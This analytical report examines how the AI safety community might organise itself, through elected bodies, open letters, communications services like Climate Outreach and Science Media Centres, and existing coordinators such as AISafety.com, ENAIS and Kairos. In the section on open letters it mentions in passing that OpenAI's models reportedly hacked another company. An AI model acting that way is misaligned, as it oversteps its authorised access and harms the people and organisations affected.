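| Give members equal access to resources | Whoever controls a needed resource gains undue influence | Money from many sources |

The principles assume that a group knows who its members are, which is harder for a community spread over several countries than for a local group that meets in one room. Equal access to resources may be harder still to achieve. Freeman's example of an unfair advantage was a printing press owned by a member's husband. The equivalent in AI safety is a private foundation's grant budget, which an elected council would not control. Freeman expected informal elites to survive alongside formal ones, and thought formal rules would mainly make the informal ones easier to challenge. Electing leaders might therefore give the community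 someone to hold responsible but leave the funder about as influential as before.

Freeman wrote from experience and did not systematically compare groups with and without formal structures. She accepted that an unstructured group can work well if it is small, has one narrow task, communicates constantly and has similar members who can do one another's jobs. Plenty of AI safety projects fit that description. Her criticism applies to work that needs the whole movement, such as setting priorities or running a national campaign. Cathy Levine's reply, *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), defended leaderless groups and called Freeman's article destructive.

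### Would the leaders have a constituency?

One commenter on the LessWrong essay asked whether people who want to pause or ban advanced AI belong to the same community as those who want to understand and align it (make it act as people intend). If they don't, a common leader would have to misrepresent one side. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, reported that more than 50,000 people had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A leader would lose many supporters at AI companies by endorsing that letter, or lose PauseAI by rejecting it. Sticking to points on which everyone agrees would avoid the split but would be of little help to a minister, as it would have been with the British bill.

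Formal leaders could also do more damage than informal ones. Another commenter cited the biblical passage in which Samuel warns the Israelites how badly a king might treat them. The LessWrong writer argued that a community that fails to choose good leaders may end up with someone like Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, whom a US jury convicted of fraud. Bankman-Fried held no elected post in EA. He gained influence by giving money away, and nobody in the movement could dismiss him, which supports the complaint about informal power. It is much less clear that an election would have helped, because he was so widely admired before FTX collapsed that he might have won. Holding office would also have tied EA's reputation even more closely to his.

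Ordinary supporters can harm a movement's reputation too. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a man linked to a violent attack had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. A body that claimed to represent everyone in AI safety would have to answer for many more people, but it could also disown someone on the community's behalf, which nobody can do while the community is unorganised.

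Some people want EA to stay decentralised. In a 2023 debate about how EA makes decisions, one contributor thought it had the worst of both worlds, because outsiders saw a single organisation but EA lacked the coordination of one. The contributor leaned towards making EA less centralised, mainly because it seemed unlikely that anyone could centralise it. They also thought that central control would stop some good projects as well as bad ones, and that early decisions would be hard to undo. They suggested modelling EA on an academic discipline such as philosophy, where people who notice that a service is missing set it up without asking permission. This model doesn't settle how to deal with people who behave badly, which the contributor considered one of the best reasons for centralising.

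### An elected parliament

Another commenter on the LessWrong essay sketched how an election might work. Representatives would have a clearly defined mandate, to stop them from overreaching. Their terms would be short, perhaps linked to the pace of AI progress, and different parts of the community would have their own seats.

To find those parts, organisers would survey people's views or collect them from LessWrong, then apply a statistical method such as k-means clustering, which sorts people with similar views into a chosen number of groups. They would produce ten alternative maps, each with about five groups, and the community would discuss which was the most reasonable. The groups on that map would have seats in a parliament or on a board.

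The limited mandate is the strongest part of the proposal because it reduces the danger of concentrated power. For example, voters could let representatives report how many voters favour a pause but not negotiate its terms. Short terms have a drawback that Freeman also saw in rapid rotation. If terms last six months, a bill that takes two years to pass would span four sets of representatives, and officials may prefer to deal with someone who will stay longer.

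The groups that clustering finds depend partly on the researcher's choices. The method will produce five groups if it is set to find five, even if opinions vary gradually, with no real divisions. A survey about timelines would separate people by when they expect powerful AI, while a survey about regulation might divide some people who agree on timelines. Relying on LessWrong posts would over-represent frequent writers and miss most of the officials, campaigners and Chinese researchers who work on the same risks.

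A commenter on the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders drew such a map by hand. Besides the circle around EA and Constellation, it had clusters for Anthropic, PauseAI, academic machine learning, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (one of the oldest AI safety organisations) and people who study how many AI systems and societies interact. The commenter cared more about whether an event invited the sharpest critics of the consensus from each cluster than about whether the clusters were equally represented. An election would not guarantee those critics a seat, since voters in each cluster might prefer someone more agreeable.

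The sketch doesn't define who could vote. The field's 1,100 or so full-time workers are the obvious electorate, but limiting the vote to them would exclude volunteers and many independent researchers. If everyone who signed the call for a moratorium could vote as well, the full-time workers would have about 2% of the votes. Adding instead the AI company employees who signed a letter in July 2026 could more than double the electorate of full-time workers and give a majority to people whose employers the body may want to regulate. The wider public also has a claim to a vote, because it would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

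Whoever chose the voters could therefore largely decide the result, and nobody has the authority to choose them. A body could avoid this problem by claiming to represent only its members. An association of thirty think tanks, for example, can honestly claim to speak for those thirty, and others can judge how much weight to give its views.

A commentary from Brookings, a think tank in Washington, suggests that the people who build AI could organise and press their employers to let them elect a representative to the company's board. The payroll would show who could vote, and the representative would take part in important decisions. But employees' pay, and often the value of their shares, depends on the company's success, so their representative could not represent AI safety as a whole.

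### What open letters can do

People worried about AI hold no elections, so they have mostly shown their collective opinion through open letters. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology. After that, it was hard to claim that only outsiders feared such an outcome. The statement proposed no specific action, which helps to explain why such different people could sign it.

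Supporters of the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* counted more than 200 signatories, including former presidents of Ireland and Colombia. The signatories wanted a clear list of prohibitions, ways to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. But they left governments to decide the list and offered only examples, such as bans on AI launching nuclear weapons and on systems that people cannot shut down. The hardest negotiations were still to come, and the signatories had not authorised anyone to negotiate on their behalf.

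The letter with the most support inside the industry is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by employees of leading AI companies. They published it in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, reasoning that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. A copy of the list saved on 28 July has 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026), and the count had reached 1,324 when Willison, a software developer, wrote about it.

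The wording made this breadth possible. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause, and did not spell out the worst dangers. People could therefore sign even if they thought it was too early to slow anything. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, nevertheless reported for CNN that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, were closer to the text, describing a way to set the pace "if needed". An association with a press officer could have issued a correction in its members' name, but each signatory could correct only what reporters said about their own view.

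A list of signatures shows who accepted a statement's wording and when, and it lets the signatories see how many others agree. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said one reason he signed was that the letter helps create common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate. This is useful when each company fears being the only one to slow down.

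The list doesn't show how many employees read the letter and declined to sign, so nobody can use it to work out what share of the workforce agrees. In the copy from 28 July, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Anonymity protects employees from their managers, but outsiders then have to trust the organisers about who signed.

The signatories also cannot negotiate as a group. Suppose the US government offered to pay for better monitoring of AI companies but refused to create any power to slow them down. Some signatories would probably accept that as a start. Leo Gao of OpenAI might not, since he wrote in a comment on the letter that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Nobody has the authority to choose between these positions for everyone who signed,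 and a revised text would need a new round of signatures.

The employees could not commit their companies either. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Gold supportive statements, but Meta declined to comment even though its chief scientist had signed. Letters can also leave officials with conflicting demands that nobody is responsible for reconciling. Shortly before the employees' letter appeared, other signatories had published one supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign that letter and set out its own position. Frazier wrote in 2024 that an earlier letter calling for a moratorium on AI development had made headlines but done nothing to slow AI down.

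### Whom do biosafety associations represent?

Biosecurity comes closer to having representatives because part of the field is an established profession. Biosafety officers help laboratories avoid infecting their staff or letting pathogens escape. Many belong to ABSA International, which was founded in the United States in 1984 and whose members elect its leaders. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations has national and regional associations of this kind as members.

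These bodies know who may vote, and their members can replace leaders who misrepresent them. When ABSA comments on a proposed laboratory rule, the regulator knows whose experience the comment reflects. ABSA's elected officers can also change their position during a consultation without collecting hundreds of signatures again.

But their mandate comes from a profession, and biosecurity is much wider than laboratory safety. DNA synthesis companies, vaccine developers, arms control diplomats, engineers who work on cleaner indoor air and programmers who build AI tools for biology mostly fall outside that profession. Most of the few specialists in the gravest biological risks probably do too. They might be able to join as individuals, but biosafety professionals would easily outvote them. Many biosafety professionals work for the universities, hospitals and companies that safety rules restrict.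 They know better than most people which rules would work in a laboratory, but they may be reluctant to ask for expensive ones because their employers would have to pay for them.

A biosafety association could speak with authority about how to contain dangerous organisms such as mirror bacteria in a laboratory, but its mandate would not cover whether anyone should create them. That decision concerns ecologists, farmers, governments and everyone else an escape might harm, and they have no vote in the association. Biosecurity specialists also use open letters to speak across professions, as they did on gene synthesis in 2026. A health ministry that wants the field's view on such a question still has to consult several groups and decide how much weight to give each.

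## Would a shared communications service help?

The staff of a communications service do not need to be elected, because they help other people speak rather than speaking on their behalf. They might tell a union official which arguments about AI the union's members find convincing, prepare a doctor for a television interview, or give a reporter a virologist's phone number.

### Climate Outreach and the Science Media Centres

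Climate Outreach, a British charity, helps people talk to the public about climate change. For its main project, Britain Talks Climate, researchers surveyed 10,385 people and grouped the British public into seven segments by core values instead of age or income. They then worked out which messages appeal to each segment and whom its members trust to deliver them. The charity trains those messengers and publishes the results as a free toolkit. It stays out of party politics, so bodies that might refuse advice from a campaign group can use its work. These range from local councils to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific panel.

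Such wide use shows that communicators value the toolkit, but to find out whether it changed their audiences' minds, researchers would have to compare those audiences with similar ones who heard ordinary messages.

Science Media Centres help journalists, and they work much faster. When a nuclear plant fails or a volcano erupts, staff contact scientists they already know, send quotes and facts to reporters, and arrange interviews. When a journal is about to publish a striking study, staff ask outside scientists to comment on its strengths and weaknesses. The first centre opened in Britain in 2002, and those in other countries run themselves under a shared charter, according to the SMC Global Network.

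New Zealand's centre has four staff and costs about NZ$1 million a year. *Evaluation of the Science Media Centre* (2020), which the consultancy MartinJenkins wrote for the ministry that provides most of this money, concluded that the centre had met five of its seven objectives. It had not directly met its aims of raising public awareness and giving the public access to science. The consultants also found that the centre had not become a gatekeeper between scientists and the press. They heard from 40 people, most of whom already used the centre's services, and warned that less engaged people might see it differently.

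The same weakness affects the centre's own research. The Science Media Centre (2025) surveyed its users in late 2024, and only 12% of the journalists and 16% of the researchers it invited completed the survey. It reported that almost 90% of respondents in both groups regarded it as independent, but people who distrusted it had little reason to respond.

Critics of the British centre worry that reporters rely on it too much. Connie St Louis, a journalism lecturer who thought the centre should close, studied 12 national newspapers in 2011 and 2012. Her report, *Impact of SMC on science reporting* (2017), found that newspapers had covered 54% of the centre's expert reactions. Of the resulting stories, 23% quoted no independent source, and only 32% of the independent sources in the others disagreed with the centre's expert. Agreement is not a fault when the evidence is clear, but 60% of the stories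 about the centre's press briefings also lacked an independent source. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, objected to a briefing on ultra-processed food because the experts had taken research money from manufacturers or held key positions in organisations that manufacturers funded, and the coverage didn't mention these ties.

An AI version would face this problem immediately, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it. Its staff would also have to decide which experts to recommend. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Reporters could reasonably treat a new centre as a lobby if it recommended only worried experts, but some AI safety donors might question funding one that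 recommended experts with a range of views. An existing centre would have less need to establish its credibility, and New Zealand's Science Media Centre has already gathered expert comments on one AI story in *AI Safety Summit in the UK* (2023).

### A Climate Outreach for AI safety

In 2026 a communications specialist with more than ten years' experience in climate work proposed on the EA Forum an AI safety equivalent of the charity Climate Outreach. The author found organisations doing each part of the charity's work, but none doing all of it. The organisations also formed two groups that barely talked to each other, one concerned with present harms such as bias and surveillance and the other with extinction. The biggest gap was in training trusted people from outside the field, such as doctors and religious leaders, to reach sceptical adults who aren't looking for information about AI.

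The author first wanted a large new survey, then suggested a cheaper pilot. Researchers would ask people in each of the seven British segments about AI, find out whom each segment trusts on the subject, and test messages on them. They would take the public's views on particular uses of AI from Public Voices in AI, a 2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes.

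The author acknowledged several weak points. The pilot assumes that the Public Voices in AI team would let others build on its work, but nobody had checked this. Research suggests that social movements shift public opinion by a few percentage points, or a little over ten at best, and that their effects on policy are weaker and more disputed. Political scientists also disagree about how much public opinion matters when economic elites want something else. The author was new to AI safety and asked readers to point out any organisation that already did this work.

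Some replies questioned whether the field needed more public engagement. One commenter didn't consider it a bottleneck, though they thought a credible organisation could help people who no longer knew whom to believe about AI. Another asked which audience was the bottleneck and suggested starting with policy audiences, then professional groups. The author conceded that public engagement was not a direct bottleneck, but replied that governments respond to issues voters care about and that time for governments to act was running out.

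*The bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a stronger case for advocacy, arguing that it now does more good than further research on AI governance. The essay cites the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, who gave advocacy, policy and governance top priority, and notes that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. But a toolkit for talking to the public would not get anyone a meeting with the Commission, and the figures support hiring people to brief officials at least as well as they support a public campaign.

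### Which messages work?

The proposal relies heavily on one study. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines which messages about AI would lead people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation (a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety), the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

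The authors wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. This method, maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. A score near zero means that respondents picked a message as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

| Theme | Overall result | Differences between groups |
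|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Especially strong among people over 65 with adult children |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across its three messages | Strong among the same older group and among women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Mental health | Low, but about zero without one unpopular message | People aged 35 to 44 were more receptive |
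| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain large gaps. But the paper shows the scores only in charts, without numerical effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how large the gaps are. Three messages are also too few to represent a whole theme. One bad message was enough to lower the score for mental health, and better writers might have produced stronger messages about existential risk. Existential risk came last or second-last in most demographic groups, not last in every group as the abstract and the 2026 proposal claim.

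People can worry about a risk even if it ranks low. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation separately surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which about 60% worry about losing control of AI. Many people may share that fear but still find it a poor reason to sign a petition. The winning theme, jobs, has a similar problem. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

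To explain the result, the authors suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond weakly to dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI. As a counterexample, they discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with influencing public opinion. They think it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

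A test of immediate reactions can't show whether people remember a message a month later or still believe it after hearing an AI company's reply. The study also didn't measure whether respondents went on to sign anything. A better test would show different messages to different groups, show no message to another group, and contact everyone again after some weeks.

The link to policy is weaker still. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over problems such as harm to children will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They accept that governments might stop at age limits or parental controls.

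ControlAI, a British campaign group, reports success with the theme that came last. Alfour (2026) wrote in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that in little more than a year the group had briefed over 150 UK lawmakers, 112 of whom had backed its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. This is the group's own count, and lawmakers who agree to a briefing may be unusually open to persuasion. The result doesn't refute the American test, because someone who briefs a lawmaker in person has time to explain an unfamiliar danger, which a single line in an online survey can't do. But it is a good reason to keep raising the subject with some audiences.

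### What became of the "national spokesperson"

Several organisations already pay or train people to talk about AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California for about a dozen experienced online creators, who had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI pays popular channels to cover the subject. The videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. This supports Climate Outreach's idea of working through people an audience already trusts, though view counts don't measure whether anyone was persuaded.

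None of these programmes is a shared service that tests messages and gives the results to everyone. In 2026 another EA Forum writer announced a society for AI risk communication, but was still looking for collaborators and advisers.

The Center for AI Safety came closer to creating a single public voice. In May 2025 it hired John Sherman, an award-winning journalist with a podcast about AI and extinction, as director of public engagement. In its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, the center called him its "national spokesperson" and promised podcasts, video advertisements, local partnerships and work with influencers.

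According to a tweet shared in *dirk's quick takes* by late November 2025, the Center fired Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood the risk. This account is second-hand and doesn't include the date he left. dirk thought the Center had given in to a pressure campaign and made the campaigners look right. One forum commenter replied that somebody should say such things, but perhaps not at an organisation that needs allies to get laws passed. Another feared that an emotionally unwell listener might take such remarks as encouragement.

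The Center knew Sherman was blunt when it hired him, since its own announcement quotes him describing everyone's families "slaughtered" by AI. But a commenter mentioned a compilation of clips from his podcast. If those clips caused the trouble, things he said on his own show became the Center's problem once he was its spokesperson. The Center could at least dismiss him. If he had been speaking for the whole field, hundreds of organisations would have shared the embarrassment, and most would have had no say in whether he stayed. Sherman still had an outlet, since The AI Risk Network's *Amplifying AI extinction risk awareness before it's too late* lists him as founder and executive director of GuardRailNow, the group behind its podcasts.

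The Center for AI Safety later advertised for a head of public engagement in its *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. In June 2026 it appointed Rochelle Nadhiri, who had run communications at the financial company Robinhood and managed a research fund at Meta (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Her job covers media relations and the way the Center presents its research, though the Center didn't call her a spokesperson in the announcement. Her appointment makes the Center less dependent on one person's remarks, but other groups have no claim on her time.

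### One message or many?

Officials have good reason to want a common message, since British groups have sometimes weakened their case by asking for incompatible things. But groups can agree on a request without agreeing on the reasons. A parents' organisation could ask for independent testing of AI systems because children befriend chatbots, and a union could ask for it because managers use AI to assess its members. The Future of Life Institute's head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer that labour unions and a conservative think tank had signed a shared declaration with aims such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". Many of these allies may not expect AI to cause mass deaths.

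A single script would also waste the best messengers. Janet Oganah, one of the Frame fellows, talks about AI mainly in connection with work. Her audience is about 70% women and includes followers in East Africa and the African diaspora. She thinks they might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community. Hank Green, who made a paid video with ControlAI for his science channel, says he leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone is silly. His viewers may trust him more because he doesn't repeat a sponsor's line.

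Tested messages can make campaigners seem dishonest. If people who mainly fear extinction talk only about jobs because that message tested better, listeners may feel deceived when they find out. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, tells strangers in bars and airports that he thinks everyone might die, and finds that they want to hear more. A shared service could avoid misleading listeners by finding people who already worry about jobs and helping them speak.

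Common wording also makes separate groups look centrally run. The critic Weiss-Blatt mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI and concluded that the movement was run from the top, although the organisations used similar language without necessarily coordinating (Fortune, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the movement the "Doomer Industrial Complex". A central toolkit would give both critics better evidence for their claims. Recruiting many speakers also does not guarantee a variety of messages. At another training camp for creators, the organisers gave dozens of participants little guidance, but a forum commenter who had read a report of the event said that they still converged on the warning that AI would kill everyone.

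The usual argument for separate voices is that if one group makes a mistake, the others can carry on. Separation protects them less if outsiders don't distinguish between the groups. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that the authorities found a manifesto in which the suspect warned of human extinction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" in general. Organisations could each condemn the attack, but they couldn't stop Lehane from grouping them together.

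In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) concluded that people should tone down their language about AI. Message testing does little to identify language that could provoke violence, because a survey of a thousand people would almost certainly miss the one listener in a million who might turn violent. A shared communications service would therefore need a rule against language that seems to excuse violence, even if that language tested well.

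Poll results, including disappointing ones, are therefore safer to share than a script. Groups that want to approach a minister together could agree on a request for that occasion. Officials would have more groups to listen to, but a parents' organisation, a union and PauseAI wouldn't have to pretend they have the same fears.

### Biosecurity and dangerous details

Biosecurity has less need for a new press office because Science Media Centres already cover disease outbreaks. MartinJenkins singled out COVID-19 as a time when New Zealand's media discussed the role of science unusually directly. But the centres' speed is dangerous when a true answer could help someone make a weapon, a risk specialists call an information hazard.

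Suppose a researcher gets a dangerous DNA sequence past a company's screening. The public should know that screening can fail, but a reporter will also ask how. An expert with ten minutes to reply may reveal the method or confirm the reporter's guess about it. A biosecurity service would need to agree in advance on what experts can discuss, train them to decline other questions, and have a specialist on call to check doubtful details.

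A shared communications service could publish most of a toolkit like Climate Outreach's without much risk. Campaigners can explain why companies should check orders, or why hospitals need better masks and cleaner air, without describing how to make a pathogen. Details of a particular screening failure should go to the company first, so it can fix the fault before anyone publishes the story.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Journalists can't easily check a warning if the evidence is confidential, and a company could call a fault hazardous just to avoid embarrassment. An independent specialist could examine the evidence in private and confirm the general finding to reporters. AI safety groups need the same check when they want to publicise that a chatbot has given advice on making a pathogen, so the two communities could share reviewers even if they kept their public messages separate.

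## What have AI safety's community coordinators achieved?

AI safety already has small versions of several of the bodies people have asked for, including a directory, a European network and an organisation that supports student groups. Others closed when their funding ran out, although their users said they had done useful work. Almost everything known about what these bodies have achieved comes from the bodies themselves, their users or their funders. Their results are harder to count than a training course's graduates, because a coordinator's best result may be somebody's decision not to start a project, which goes unrecorded unless that person mentions it.

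### A directory made from other people's lists

AISafety.com lists courses, communities, jobs, events, training programmes and funders for people who work in AI safety or want to. Søren Elverlin, who founded a Danish AI safety group in 2016, bought the domain in 2017. Volunteers did much of the early work on the directory, and Elverlin paid some of the costs himself.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker concerned with humanity's long-term survival, now provides about $100,000 a year, according to AISafety.com. This pays for one full-time and one part-time employee, plus costs such as web hosting. More than 30 volunteers help with development, design and user research, usually for one project at a time.

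The directory's builders mostly reused existing lists. *Resources for AI Safety*, the post that introduced the directory, credits 80,000 Hours for the job listings and the introductory video, and a separate list of funders for the funding page. The lists of communities, events and training programmes came from Alignment Ecosystem Development, a volunteer group that also maintains a question-and-answer site with a chatbot and an online course. The builders knew about the earlier lists and chose not to compile their own, which makes this one of the few documented cases of these bodies avoiding duplicate work. They avoided less duplication than it appears, however, because several of the lists came from the group behind the directory, and part of the work was reorganising that group's own material.

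It is harder to tell whether the directory saves anyone else work. *Map of AI Safety v2* describes the first version, launched in 2023, as a popular reference tool that was redesigned after users sent feedback, but it gives no visitor numbers. Even a large number would mostly show that people wanted the information, since someone who looks up a list of research groups may still found another just like them.

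The directory also has a public list of *Volunteer projects*, with a contact and a status for each. One entry, for a network of remote places to live and work that could withstand a global catastrophe, has the status "Seeking owner". The list resembles the shared spreadsheet that an invitee to the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum wanted, but it covers projects that need volunteers and leaves out established organisations' plans. AISafety.com's team also has an entry for the site, in which they ask for help with promotion and search rankings, so they evidently think that many of the people it could help have yet to find it.

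If the grant ended, two people would lose their pay. The lists would stay online for a while, but volunteers who join for a single project are unlikely to do the dull work of checking old entries.

### Two services that ran out of money

AI Safety Support did more for individuals. It offered career coaching, free health coaching and operations services, including fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organisation receives and manages grants for a project that has no legal entity of its own. It also ran a newsletter, a chat workspace and a page of links.

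By July 2022, AI Safety Support had received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund and $25,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, an entry in the EA Forum's reference pages. Nearly half of this recorded funding came from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in November 2022. AI Safety Support shut down in July 2023.

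The dates suggest a connection, but nobody has confirmed one. A reader of *Shutting Down AI Safety Support* asked whether anything besides funding had caused the closure, and another commenter replied that, as far as they knew, lack of funding was the only reason. The same commenter warned that a service like this is hard to restart, because people who stop getting paid find other work. A six-month gap between grants could therefore end such a service permanently, even if a new funder then appeared.

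The thank-you messages under the closure post are the main evidence of what the organisation achieved. One user had relied on its fiscal sponsorship, health coaching, newsletter and chat workspace, and had probably used other services without realising who provided them. Such work is hard to fund partly because people who don't know who provides a service can't tell a grant-maker that they would miss it.

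Arkose, a later advising service, kept much better records but also closed. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-to-one calls with 311 professionals who might move into AI safety, and reported that 78% said their first call had sped up their involvement. Only 52% gave feedback straight after that call, so the figure may be too high if satisfied people were more likely to reply promptly. "Sped up" could also mean anything from getting a new job to reading a few articles sooner.

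Arkose, an advising service, applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and several minor ones before it closed. It attributed the closure to a lack of funding and said it had received little or no feedback. The funders may have had good reasons for not supporting it, such as the cost of each call or the possibility that callers would have joined the field anyway. Because they did not explain those reasons, Arkose would have had to guess how to redesign the service to suit them, as will the next person to propose one.

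### Networks for organisers

Researchers and organisers started the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) in April 2023, having seen that groups in Europe had little contact with one another. At the launch, ENAIS offered to connect people with nearby events and opportunities. It said it was staying within one continent because European groups had to deal with the EU's AI Act and their members could travel freely between most of the countries involved.

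The monthly calls are the part of ENAIS's work that most resembles coordination. Its *There are now monthly coordination calls for European AIS field builders* advertised them in late 2024, along with a newsletter and a directory of members. According to notes from one 25-minute call, the organisers set aside three minutes to introduce at most two newcomers and six minutes for announcements. One newcomer, who was trying to build an AI safety community in Brussels, wanted to learn what was going on to decide what to focus on.

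The call was well timed for that person because they had not yet committed to a project. Nobody recorded whether they changed their plans. Two established groups with overlapping courses would need far longer than six minutes to agree which should stop, though they might discover the overlap and arrange to talk.

ENAIS has since put much of its effort into teaching. It helps organise AI Safety Collab, the shared introductory course for local groups, which was recruiting for another round in winter 2026. In 2025 it added a more advanced course on AI policy. That autumn it advertised for a remote executive director to work roughly 20 to 25 hours a week. A part-time post for a whole continent fits Marius Wenk's complaint that ENAIS had too little money to become the international body he wanted.

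Kairos, founded in 2024, chose a narrower role. It supports university AI safety groups and, through a mentoring programme called SPAR, people starting research careers. It soon took on funding work too, when Open Philanthropy closed its own programme for university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups over to Kairos. Open Philanthropy explained that it generally prefers to move small grants programmes elsewhere, and had already passed its EA groups to CEA. It had seen no clear candidate for the AI safety groups until Kairos, which it thought had a strong team and a good record.

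The transfer probably saved some work, because Kairos was already in touch with these groups and the funder no longer had to assess them separately. But a student group that Kairos turns down now has one fewer place to ask for funding. The praise for Kairos comes from the organisation that chose it, so it is better evidence of the funder's confidence than of results.

There is some evidence that student groups influence careers. In a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 25% named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers. Open Philanthropy found some respondents through organisations that recruit and train people, which would tend to raise the figure. The survey also predates Kairos, so it supports Kairos's decision to work with student groups but doesn't show how well Kairos does that work.

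Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship trains students to run such groups. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that most participants have since gone into research, even though their experience would suit them to organising. It also cites an estimate by Kairos and the research centre Constellation that about 2,000 AI safety research fellows would be trained in 2026, compared with about 300 in everything else. A policy institute whose fellowship drew thousands of applications found only a few qualified people who wanted to help run it.

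A coordinator is well placed to notice an imbalance like this, because each fellowship sees only its own applicants. But most of Kairos's fellows still chose research, even though they must know better than most people that the field is short of organisers. According to the guide, research usually looks better on a CV and often pays more.

Unlike these service providers, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a membership association. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, days before governments met there for an AI summit. People who meet at a conference may go on to work together, but attendance is a poor measure of coordination. Better evidence would be members continuing to pay after the novelty had worn off, or using the association to settle a question that had divided them.

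### Who owns which project?

The Meta Coordination Forum addressed duplication more directly by trying to settle who would do what. This invitation-only meeting of EA's community-builders took place in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 2023. It succeeded earlier leaders' meetings and covered AI safety only as one of EA's causes. One commenter on the announcement said they knew of many people who did community-building only for AI safety and had not been invited.

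CEA's *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (2023) explains how the meeting was supposed to work. Attendees would first answer a survey and write memos, which the organisers would use to identify disagreements that affected real decisions. The organisers would also compile a list of important projects. Towards the end of the meeting, attendees would rank the proposals and assign owners to the highest-ranked ones. CEA would then publish the projects that nobody had taken, so that people who hadn't attended could take them on.

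CEA called the forum "not a collective decision-making body" and expected the 43 attendees to still disagree about many things when they left. It hoped the meeting would lead to better-informed plans, but thought most changes would be small because attendees had already spent years on these questions. It also asked other people not to delay their own projects because of the meeting. That was sensible, because a private meeting of senior people can lead others to assume that somebody is already dealing with a problem.

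CEA never published the project list. It explained that the summaries it had already released had attracted little attention, and that the organisers were busy with another event and would have had to ask every project owner what they were happy to share. These reasons are understandable, but publishing the list was the part of the plan most likely to prevent duplication. The list was meant for people outside the event, who were the most likely to start a duplicate project by accident because, unlike the 43 attendees, they had no chance to ask about others' plans over lunch.

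Besides the survey results and the brainstorm, the forum produced memos on subjects such as EA's growth rate and the role of charitable giving. Without the list of projects, outsiders can't check which ones found owners or whether the owners finished them. The forum may well have changed some plans, and attendees may have avoided conflicts that outsiders never heard about. CEA ran another forum in 2024, so the organisers presumably thought the first was worthwhile.

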